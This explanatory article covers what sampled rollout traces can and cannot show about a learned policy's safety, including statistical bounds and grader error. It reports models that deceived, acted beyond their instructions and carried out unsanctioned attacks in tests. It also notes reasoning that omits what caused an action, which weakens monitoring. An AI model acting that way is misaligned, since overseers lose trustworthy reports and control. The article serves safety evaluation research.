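# Rollout traces as evidence of a learned policy's safety: what sampled behaviour does and does not show

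## What a rollout trace is and which safety claims it can bear on

A policy is a rule that maps what an artificial agent observes to its next action, or to probabilities over the actions open to it. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer's instructions. Nobody can tell by reading the numbers in a large network whether it will steer a car into a wall or delete a file that the user wanted to keep, so engineers run the policy and inspect what it does. One such run is called a rollout, and the record of it is a trace. Developers of walking robots, driverless cars and language-model agents (language models that act by operating software) judge their policies partly in this way.

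In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) reviewed methods for checking the safety of software-controlled machines, such as cars and aircraft. They noted that engineers can prove some properties of a small network by analysing its weights, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this. Running the system is then often the only feasible option. How strongly the resulting traces support a safety claim depends on the claim.

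### The parts of a rollout

A rollout begins in some state of an environment, which is everything the policy acts on, such as a road, a simulator, or a computer with files and a web browser. The policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and this repeats until the task ends or the rollout reaches its time limit. The trace lists the states or observations and the actions in order. For a language-model agent, it may also include the reasoning the model wrote along the way.

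A safety property is a condition that a trace either satisfies or violates. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Properties of this kind forbid an event, so a single violation makes the whole trace a failure. A requirement that something good eventually happen is harder to refute, because a robot that has not yet reached its goal may still get there. A deadline removes this difficulty. If the robot must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds, we can tell after 100 seconds whether it succeeded, which is one reason to give every rollout a time limit.

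The failure probability, written p, is the chance that a rollout fails:

p = P(trace violates the property)

Chance enters in several places. The tester draws the starting state at random from some distribution. The policy may itself choose at random, as a language model does when it samples each next word from a list of probabilities. The environment adds more: a robot slips on ice, a sensor gives a noisy reading, another driver brakes, a web search returns different pages on different days. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, put all this in a compact form. They write x for the starting state and Z for all the randomness that comes from the agent and the environment, which the tester neither sees nor controls. The function c(x, Z) equals 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then an average over random starting states X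 and random Z:

p = E[c(X, Z)]

We write f(x) for the chance of failure from starting state x. Then p is the average of f(x) over all starting states, weighted by how often each one comes up.

In one experiment, Uesato and colleagues tested a policy that drives a simulated car. The starting state was the shape of the track, which a program generated at random, and a failure was any collision with a wall. In another, a simulated humanoid had to stay on its feet. The starting state was a standing posture, and the rollout failed if the head dropped below a fixed height. A value of p from the driving test applies only to that policy, simulator, time limit and way of generating tracks. The same policy may well have a different p on tracks with tighter bends, even though its weights are the same.

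### Why testers examine traces rather than single actions

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports that most work on verifying neural networks looks at single calls, such as labelling one image. A policy is called many times in a row, and a score for single actions doesn't measure how each action changes the situation in which the policy must choose the next.

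*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which a robot has to cross slippery ice to a target without falling into a hole. On open ice, the robot goes where the policy directs it ten times in twelve and slides to one side or the other in the remaining two. Suppose a learned policy picks the same action as an expert policy in every state except one, where its action leads into a hole. Its action-by-action accuracy would be almost perfect, but it could do far worse than the expert in actual play.

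How much worse the learned policy does depends on where the bad position is. In a layout with 50 positions, a policy that chooses the wrong action in one of them has an accuracy of 98%. If every route to the target runs through that position, about ten in twelve of the rollouts that reach it end in the hole on the next move. If it is in a corner that the robot never enters, the learned policy does as well as the expert. Accuracy is 98% in both cases, but traces distinguish them, because how often the robot visits a position during a rollout depends on both the policy and the ice.

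Chakraborty and colleagues measured such a gap by playing 100 games on each of 1,000 random layouts, with a limit of 1,000 steps. An expert policy computed by exact methods reached the target in 93% of games, and a neural network trained to imitate it did so in 81%. The expert policy was optimal, so its failures in the other 7% of games came from the ice and the layouts, not from bad decisions. A failing trace is therefore evidence about a policy and its environment together, and determining which caused the failure takes further work.

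Small chances of error also add up within a rollout. A policy with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake at each step will make such a mistake in 63% of 1,000-step rollouts. Whether some actions are safe also depends on what came before them. Deleting a folder is harmless if the user has just asked for it but a failure if the user said to leave it alone, and only the earlier part of the trace distinguishes the two. The earlier trace also matters for policies with a memory, because their next action depends on past observations as well as the current one.

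### Three claims about safety

People who call a policy safe or unsafe on the strength of its traces may mean quite different things. Three claims need separating:

- The can-fail claim: from at least one starting state, the policy can violate the safety property. In symbols, f(x) is greater than 0 for some x.
- The rate claim: on a stated distribution of starting states, the policy fails at most this often. The average of f(x), which is p, lies below some number.
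- The never-fails claim: the policy cannot fail from any starting state in a stated set. Here f(x) is 0 for every x in the set.

If a trace really does contain a violation, it proves that the policy can fail. It also refutes any claim that the policy never fails from a set of starting states that includes the trace's own. Later good behaviour doesn't change either result. A passing trace proves that the policy can behave safely from that starting state, which hardly anyone doubted, but it neither proves nor refutes the claim that the policy never fails.

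Corso and colleagues call the search for a failing trace falsification, and they treat estimating p as a separate task. Uesato and colleagues also separate the two. This makes sense because a failure found by deliberate search is little evidence of how often failures occur. The tester may have tried a million odd situations to find it, or it may require a gust of wind that no aircraft will meet in a century. Corso and colleagues therefore list an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure given a model of how probable each disturbance is.

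A rate claim needs many traces, started from states drawn at random from the distribution specified in the claim. The result is usually an upper confidence bound on the failure probability p, computed by a method that gives a bound below the true p at most a stated fraction of the time. Such a claim can still be supported when a few rollouts fail. One failure in 100,000 random rollouts proves that the policy can fail, but it is also good evidence that p is below 1 in 10,000.

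A low p also doesn't rule out a starting state from which the policy always fails. If that state comes up once in 10,000 draws, it adds only 1 in 10,000 to the average. When chance determines the starting states in deployment, p is a fair summary of the risk. But if people can choose them, as users of a language model do by typing the prompt, someone may deliberately choose the state from which the policy always fails.

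### When one trace settles a starting state

Many neural-network policies always take the action to which the network gives the highest probability, and some simulators have no random element. When both are true, the same starting state produces the same trace every time, so f(x) can only be 0 or 1, and a single rollout is enough to determine its value for that state up to the time limit.

If the policy has no memory, a safe trace also shows that every state along the way is a safe starting state for as many steps as the rollout had left. If the trace returns to an earlier state, the agent will repeat the same loop forever, so it will stay safe beyond the time limit too. But if no state repeats, a safe trace of 1,000 steps doesn't show whether step 1,001 is safe.

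A tester can make a random simulator repeatable by fixing the seed of its random-number generator. A trace then establishes the outcome for that starting state and seed, but other seeds may give different outcomes. If the seed varies, testing even one starting state takes many rollouts. If the policy fails from a state once in 1,000 attempts on average, 100 rollouts from that state will show no failures about 90% of the time.

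### One unsafe starting state in 10,000

Sampling has a limit even in the easy, deterministic case. Suppose that a policy may face any of 10,000 starting states and fails from exactly one of them. A tester who does not know this picks 300 starting states at random, without repeats, and runs one rollout from each. Picking 300 at random amounts to shuffling all 10,000 and taking the first 300, and the unsafe state is equally likely to land anywhere in the shuffled list. The chance that the tester misses it is therefore

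(10,000 − 300) / 10,000 = 0.97

So 97 in 100 testers would see no failures from a policy that can fail. A perfect record barely helps distinguish a policy with no unsafe state from a policy with one, since testers would get it every time in the first case and 97% of the time in the second.

The chance of catching the unsafe state grows only in proportion to the number of rollouts. It takes 5,000 rollouts to reach a 50% chance and 9,500 to reach 95%. After 9,999 clean rollouts, the last state could still be the unsafe one. Where the starting states form a continuous range, as the postures of a humanoid do, no finite number of rollouts covers them all. More generally, Corso and colleagues note that a black-box tester, who sees only a system's inputs and outputs, may need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples to prove that the system has no failures.

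The same 300 rollouts are much better evidence against a common fault. If 100 of the 10,000 starting states were unsafe, the tester would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. A clean record therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 1 in 100 starting states are unsafe, but it gives almost no support to the claim that none are.

A sample of rollouts can show that the policy never fails only if we also know something about the untested states. Suppose the 10,000 states fall into 250 groups of 40, and the policy and the environment provably treat all the states in a group alike. Then 250 rollouts, one from each group, would settle whether the policy ever fails. Without knowing about the groups, even 9,999 rollouts could not show that it never does. That knowledge has to come from a proof or some other argument about how the policy and the environment work, because it can't be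 learned from the traces alone.

### A decision that rested on failures

A developer can often act on traces of bad behaviour long before it could rely on traces of good behaviour. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model had also scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

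Any trace in which the model deceived someone proved that it could deceive, even if every other trace was clean. OpenAI did not need to know how often deception would occur among its customers before it held the model back. A perfect score on the same tests would not have shown that the model never deceives.

The claim that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors is about a rate, though, and such claims hold only for the tests behind them. Results for GPT-6 Astra, the version that OpenAI did release, show how much the choice of test can matter. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose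 findings Jackson quotes, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because the two tests used different starting situations and definitions of failure, and so estimated a different p.

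## Deciding whether a trace shows safe behaviour

A recorded trace is a list of events, so a grader has to label each trace safe or failed before anyone can count failures. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. For a robot whose position and speed are on record, a short program can often label traces exactly. For a language-model agent that orders medicines or handles refunds, the grader makes mistakes, which carry over into any estimate of p.

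### Safety properties as formulas

Engineers often write safety properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Signal Temporal Logic is a version for measured quantities such as speed and distance. It has operators for "always" (G, for globally), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), each with a time window. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from every obstacle during a 60-second rollout. If d(t) is its distance from the nearest obstacle at time t, the property is

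G[0, 60] (d(t) ≥ 0.5)

A program checks this by comparing every recorded distance with 0.5, and it fails the trace at the first smaller reading. If the robot moves at two metres per second and the log has one reading per second, the robot can pass too close to an obstacle between readings, and the check will miss it. An engineer can also nest operators, for example to require that a robot that breaks a speed limit drop back below it within two seconds, so that only a longer violation fails the trace.

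A bare pass or fail doesn't show how close the robot came. A margin score keeps that information:

margin = the smallest value of d(t) − 0.5 during the rollout

A trace passes if its margin is positive and fails if it is negative. If a robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from obstacles, a trace whose closest approach was two metres scores 1.5, and one whose closest approach was 51 centimetres scores 0.01.

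In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) used such margins to judge policies for the video game Mario Kart and for a small mobile robot, without looking inside the policies. For each property, they computed the total margin over all traces, the worst single margin, and the average margin among failing traces. After they retrained the policies to correct the weaknesses, the share of passing traces rose by an average of 43.8% across six properties, and the total margin improved for all six. The worst margin improved for only three. For the other three, the worst violation was no milder than before, which a tester who looked only at pass rates would have missed.

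A margin in metres can't be compared with one in metres per second. A small margin also doesn't necessarily mean a high failure probability, because a precise robot may safely pass obstacles one centimetre away.

### Harm that comes later, or that the property leaves out

A rollout can end before the harm occurs. For example, suppose a truck moving along a line of cells must not run off the end. At each step, it can change its speed by at most one cell per step before it moves. With five cells left and a speed of 2, it accelerates to 3 and moves three cells, leaving two. Braking to 2 on the next step uses up those cells, and braking to 1 on the step after takes the truck over the end. A rollout that ends just after the acceleration contains no violation, even though the truck can no longer avoid one.

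The same thing happens with language-model agents. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), a trace ends when the agent gives its final answer, refuses the task or reaches a turn limit. If the agent gives a stranger access to a shared folder, the trace could end before the stranger opens it and anything leaks. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes test traces in which a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. A tester can run longer rollouts, or write a property that forbids the early step, such as granting the access. The second option makes short traces informative, but someone has to foresee how the harm could happen.

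A complete trace can also pass because the property being checked doesn't cover the harm that matters. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used traces from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents retrieve results and place orders in simulated patient records. Ghafouri took 38 correct traces in which the agent checked a laboratory result before placing an order, and deleted the check. The benchmark's grader passed all 38 because the order was still right. A program that examined each step caught all 38, but it missed all 60 traces in which Ghafouri had swapped in the wrong medical code, all of which the benchmark's grader caught.

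The gap can be wider in a commercial system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check that could block a release failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. It flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review found 23 distinct defects. The main cause was that the check never used the notes written by a model that scored the agent's replies. That model noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations.

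Testers also have to decide whether an attempt counts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only harmful actions that the agent carried out, not those that it proposed or that the system blocked. This rule suits a claim about harm done under the same safeguards, but not one about what the policy would do without them.

### Failures that no policy could have avoided

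Some failing traces end in outcomes that no policy could have prevented. If another car swerves into a driverless car's path a metre ahead, no choice of action may prevent the crash. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) developed a way to separate these cases in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. They call a state safe if some policy, not necessarily the one under test, could avoid every forbidden outcome from there, whatever random events occur. A policy has a bug at a safe state if following it from there can still lead to a forbidden outcome. A fault is a decision that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. The truck's policy had a bug at every safe state on the way to the end of the line, but the fault was its decision to accelerate.

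To find bugs and faults, the team first generated failing traces with a search that favours dangerous random outcomes. A program called a test oracle then searched for a safe alternative from each state along a trace. It tries an action and checks every outcome that could follow, then every action available after each outcome, and so on. If any outcome leads to unavoidable failure, it discards the action and tries another. If no action survives, the state is unsafe. A plan that loops forever without harm counts as safe. The program works backwards along the failing trace to find the decision at which safety was lost.

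The team tested this on neural-network policies for tasks such as sliding-tile puzzles, trucks on a line and balancing a pole. The oracle settled almost all states in a fraction of a second. The best version found at least one fault in 86% of the failing traces, and nearly always exactly one. This figure doesn't show how often learned policies cause their own failures in general, because the traces came from a search that steered towards danger, and for many tasks the team had deliberately picked policies known to be unsafe. A failure may also have been avoidable even if no fault was identified in its trace, because to confirm a fault the program must show that no safe alternative remained afterwards, which can take much longer than finding a safe alternative.

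The definition of a safe state is also strict, because it requires certainty. On the slippery ice of Frozen Lake, there may be no route that rules out sliding into a hole. If so, every failure starts from an unsafe state, and a policy that falls in nine times in ten has no more bugs than one that falls in once in ten. In such cases, it is more useful to compare a policy's failure rate with that of the best available policy, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their expert.

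Unavoidable failures still count towards p. If a robot in service will sometimes start from a position where it cannot avoid failing, the people around it bear that risk, whoever is to blame. Knowing what was at fault matters for deciding whether to fix the policy or the conditions in which people use it.

An exhaustive search needs a model of every possible outcome, which nobody has for an agent on the open web. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the same agent on variations of a task it failed. A language model proposes a cause for the failure, such as stopping before saving a report. The system then builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, the data or the file format. If the error recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks, the researchers attribute it to the agent's behaviour. If it never recurs, they treat it as specific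 to the original task. Before using the grader, they check that it passes a reference solution and fails an agent that does nothing.

### What the grader of an agent gets to see

For language-model agents, testers usually combine programs with a judge, a language model that assesses traces. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a program checks whatever it can verify directly, such as the arguments of a command or a change to a file, and the judge handles violations that depend on what the user meant. The failure rate excludes traces for which the verdict remains unclear and no other violation is found. This makes the rate too low if unclear traces fail more often than the rest.

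Judges need to see more than the agent's final message. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) compares several grading methods with the verdicts of its full procedure, which includes human review of doubtful cases. Grading only the final message missed 22% of the unsafe traces, a model judging the meaning of the trace missed 11%, and a combination of programmed checks and a model missed 3%.

Even these figures can overstate a grader's skill, because a grader that flags traces at random will catch some failures by luck. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this effect in a simulated customer-support desk. He inserted single faults into correct runs, so that each faulty trace had a correct version to compare it with. Four types of fault left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but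 it flagged the correct versions just as often. When the same model read the full trace and checked each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at spotting promises the agent had invented in its reply.

Ghafouri used the same pairing of faulty and correct traces to test six judges on 416 faulty clinical traces. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct traces and could not pick out faults that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full trace, including what the record system returned, they flagged faulty traces 75 percentage points more often than their correct counterparts.

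### What written reasoning adds

An action record shows that an agent deleted a folder, but not whether it misread the request or expected the user not to notice. The model's written reasoning may distinguish the two, and it may also reveal a harmful plan that the agent had no chance to carry out. Mohammadi cites evidence that monitors given this reasoning can far outperform those given only actions and outputs.

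How far a tester can rely on the written reasoning in a trace depends on the action. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states the necessary condition that, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in the text in a form that a monitor can read. This condition does not cover harmful actions that the model can choose without reasoning in writing.

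Written reasoning can also leave out what caused an action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues this from a range of experiments. In one, researchers slipped an answer into the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers traced the internal computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for approximate sums, but when asked how it did the sum, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying digits. A network can do part of the work in its internal layers, and the text need not report that part. These are older models, and Barez and colleagues note a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. They still recommend reading the reasoning as a monitoring aid, though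 not as a sufficient explanation.

So a written plan to deceive the user is strong evidence that a policy is unsafe, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that it is safe. Such reasoning can even mislead the grader. When Ghafouri added the agent's reasoning to the full trace, the judges did no better overall, and their detection of misreported clinical values fell by 18 percentage points. This may not conflict with the evidence Mohammadi cites. Reasoning can expose a bad intention, but an agent that has misread a number will probably repeat the mistake in its reasoning. A tester can guard against the drop in detection by grading the actions alone first, then using the reasoning only to add failures.

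### Correcting for missed failures

Let s be the share of failing traces that the grader flags, and suppose for now that it never flags a safe one. A trace then gets a flag only if the rollout fails, which has probability p, and the grader catches the failure, which has probability s. Therefore

recorded failure rate = s × p

An upper confidence bound computed from the flags bounds s × p, so we divide it by s to get an upper bound on p.

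If a perfect grader flags none of 3,000 random rollouts, the upper bound on p is about 0.1% at 95% confidence, as derived in the next section. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%. If it catches 20%, the bound rises to 0.1% / 0.2 = 0.5%, the same as a perfect grader would give with 600 unflagged rollouts.

False alarms don't invalidate this bound, since they can only add flags. They do distort an estimate of p from a record that contains flags. If t is the share of safe traces that the grader correctly passes, the share of all traces that it flags is

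q = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a grader that flags 10% of traces and catches 20% of failures. The true failure rate is then 50% if the grader raises no false alarms, and 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of safe traces.

They also argue that a record with no flags cannot bound the true rate. This is correct for their own blocking check, which caught none of the 23 defects, so s could be zero. It is too pessimistic for a grader known to catch at least some minimum share of failures, as the 3,000-rollout example shows. But the calculation needs a cautious value of s rather than the best guess. In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3% to 54.7%. If those figures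 applied to single traces, the bound would be 0.45% with s at 22% and 1.6% with s at 6.3%.

### How often graders miss failures

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, graders range from almost perfect to almost useless. Li and colleagues tested graders on 1,000 agent traces, 497 of them unsafe, whose labels human reviewers had checked. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies agents that keep a memory over long use, compares a judge's verdicts with a person's. The table shows some results from both studies and one from Ghafouri. The last column is 0.1% divided by the share of failures caught.

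| Grader and source | Failures caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged | Upper bound on p after 3,000 rollouts with no failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues | 87% | 40% | 0.11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues | 71% | 18% | 0.14% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Li and colleagues | 3.8% | under 1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, Ghafouri | 89% | 5% | 0.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *Remembering More, Risking More* | 99% | 17% | 0.10% |

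Llama Guard, a model built to flag unsafe content, missed nearly all of the unsafe traces. A grader that catches most failures can still raise many false alarms. At GPT-5.4's rate, 3,000 safe rollouts would produce about 1,200 flags, which people would have to check before anyone could report a clean record. Any real failure they dismissed would lower s. False alarms are an even bigger problem when the harm is rare. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to detect unintended side effects, such as unwanted purchases, in web-agent traces. It caught between 32% and 76% of the traces with side effects, depending on what page information it was given, but only about one flag in 14 was correct.

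A value of s measured on one set of traces may not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of Lù and colleagues' data in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest traces, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The judges were assessing task success, but the same problem can affect safety verdicts. For example, GPT-6 Astra received half as many flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, but that means half as many failures only if the grader caught the same share of failures for both models.

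Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of traces, including ones that the judge passed. Each trace's chance of selection is known, so an error found in a trace with a 10% chance of selection represents about ten errors in the whole set. In their simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates left the scores off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and random checks reduced the largest error to under 0.3 points. Rare failures are harder to audit. If one rollout in 1,000 fails, a check of 360 traces out of 3,000 will probably include no failures, and 360 clean traces by themselves only bound the failure rate p at about 0.8%.

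Human labels aren't perfect either. When two people classified errors in agent traces for *AlphaDiana* (2026), their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Precise criteria seem to help. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), where graders had a written safety criterion for each case, a judge matched the human consensus on 96% of traces. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. If people and judges tend to overlook the same failures, a value of s measured against human labels will be too high, and the corrected bound on p will be too low.

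## How tightly a failure-free record bounds the failure probability

Suppose a policy passes all n of its test rollouts and the grader catches every failure. Dividing failures by rollouts gives an estimate of zero for the failure probability p, whether n is 10 or 10 million, so the estimate doesn't reflect how much evidence the record provides. It is more useful to calculate how large p could be before a clean record became implausible.

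If each rollout fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A policy that fails 5% of the time gets through 30 rollouts without a failure about 21% of the time, so 30 clean rollouts are weak evidence against such a failure rate. A policy that fails 20% of the time manages it only about once in 800 attempts. We pick a small chance α, usually 5%, and find the value of p at which a clean record has exactly that chance:

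(1 − p)^n = α

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

This value is the upper confidence bound at confidence level 1 − α. For large n it is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence, and it is about 4.6/n at 99%. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for judging the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had.

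### Records with one or more failures

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published a method that also covers records with failures. If k rollouts failed, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures equals α. For one failure, the equation is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = α

The table gives the bounds at 95% confidence.

| Rollouts | Upper bound on p with no failures | Upper bound on p with one failure |
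|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

In large samples, one failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A long record with a few failures can therefore be better evidence than a short clean one. Two failures in 3,000 rollouts give a bound of 0.21%, while 300 clean rollouts give only 1%. Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper end after a clean record is about 3.7/n.

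Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case from a nuclear power plant. The utility wanted to show with 99% confidence that the reactor's shutdown software would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. This takes 4,603 simulated emergencies with no failures, or 6,636 with one failure. But the regulator would not have accepted software with a known fault, however good its overall record, so any failure would have led to a repair and a new test.

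### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level means that, over many tests, at most 5% of the procedure's bounds fall below the true failure probability p. It doesn't follow that, for a given policy with a clean record, there is a 95% chance that p is below the bound.

For example, suppose a company trains 1,000 policies and tests each with 300 rollouts. Ten of them fail 0.1% of the time, and the other 990 fail 2% of the time. About seven of the good policies and two or three of the bad ones get a clean record, and with it a bound of 1%. The procedure still works as stated, because the bound is too low in only about 16 of the 1,000 tests, including some with one failure. But for a customer who sees only the clean records, the bound is too low roughly a quarter of the time. If most of the company's policies had been good, the same clean records would have been far more reassuring.

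The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate of p. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a screening test for newborns that gave about 13,000 correct negative results before its first positive, for the daughter of one of the three. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the test's false-alarm rate. At that rate, the chance that the child had the rare disorder was 1.8%, but at their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%. The cautious assumption about the test therefore understated the child's risk. A tester could make the same mistake when a grader raises its first flag after thousands of safe traces, by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate and dismissing the flag.

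### Why testing alone cannot establish very small probabilities

A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many clean rollouts. This becomes a serious obstacle for systems such as aircraft controls, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that its failure rate is constant and that the tester starts out treating every possible rate as equally plausible. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

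t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another billion is about one in a million. To have a 50% chance of another billion, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without a failure, which would take 114,000 years.

A tester with good reasons to trust the program could start from a more favourable belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how favourable it would have to be for the tester to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the program had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the tester must already have put that chance at 46% before the test. The 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the tester's initial belief.

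Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take over a million years on average with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from how quickly six programs had improved over cycles of testing and repair, and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

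The obstacle is smaller for systems that people use rarely and can test quickly. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, the wait for a failure falls to 16 days if a system handles one input a month in service and a tester can run one every tenth of a second. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They noted that cheap computing allows much longer simulated tests, but that trust in the test equipment and in the pass/fail judgement then becomes the limit. Three million clean rollouts may be feasible for a policy in a fast simulator. But if there is a 1% chance that the grader cannot detect some kind of failure, more rollouts with the same grader won't reduce that chance.

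One response is to require less reliability from the software. In the early 1990s, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk also had to have separate protection. Strigini (2025) similarly said in a workshop talk that a formal argument may show that a safety claim is outlandish, but a more modest version of the claim may still be provable.

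### Adding prior knowledge

In the Bayesian approach, the tester treats p as uncertain and describes beliefs about it with a probability distribution, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The prior's parameters a and b act roughly like counts of failures and passes already seen. After k failures in n rollouts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

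Setting a and b to 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally likely. After a clean record, p then has a 95% probability of lying below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is almost the same as the ordinary bound. For the reactor software, Littlewood and Wright calculated that this approach requires 4,602 clean tests instead of 4,603. Unlike the ordinary bound, the result gives a probability for p itself, but it holds only for someone who believed the prior.

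Few testers would accept a uniform prior on the failure probability, because it gives even odds that the policy fails more than half the time. The choice of prior also matters a great deal when the data contain no failures to outweigh it. Winkler and colleagues considered a new contrast agent (a substance that makes organs show up on scans) that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. Several priors that statisticians regard as neutral gave 95% bounds on the probability of such a reaction ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

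Winkler and colleagues therefore favour a prior based on existing knowledge. An older agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they set the mean of their prior for the new agent to that rate and assumed a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 cases without a serious reaction, their upper bound on the risk was 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives 1.8%.

But much of this improvement comes from the shape of the curve they fitted, a beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. It implies a 66% chance that the new agent's risk was below one in a million, before any patient had received it. Knowing the old agent's risk doesn't justify such optimism. A tester who specifies an average and one percentile and lets software choose the rest of the curve can easily adopt a belief like this without noticing.

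Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, applied the Bayesian approach to policies that land a simplified aircraft in simulation. A landing counted as safe only if position, speed, pitch and leg contact were all within limits at touchdown, and a policy was required to land safely at least 95% of the time. They started from a uniform prior and updated it after every rollout. From the 30th rollout on, they approved a policy once the probability that it met the requirement reached 95% and rejected it once that probability fell to 5%. If neither happened within 100 rollouts, they left the decision open.

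They rejected nine of the 12 policies, approved one and left two undecided. One of the undecided policies had landed safely in 95.7% of its rollouts. A tester who only compared this figure with the requirement would have approved the policy, but the probability that it met the requirement was only 57%. With a uniform prior, even a policy that never fails needs 58 rollouts for approval, so the method makes the decision rule clearer but doesn't shorten the test.

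### Conservative Bayesian inference

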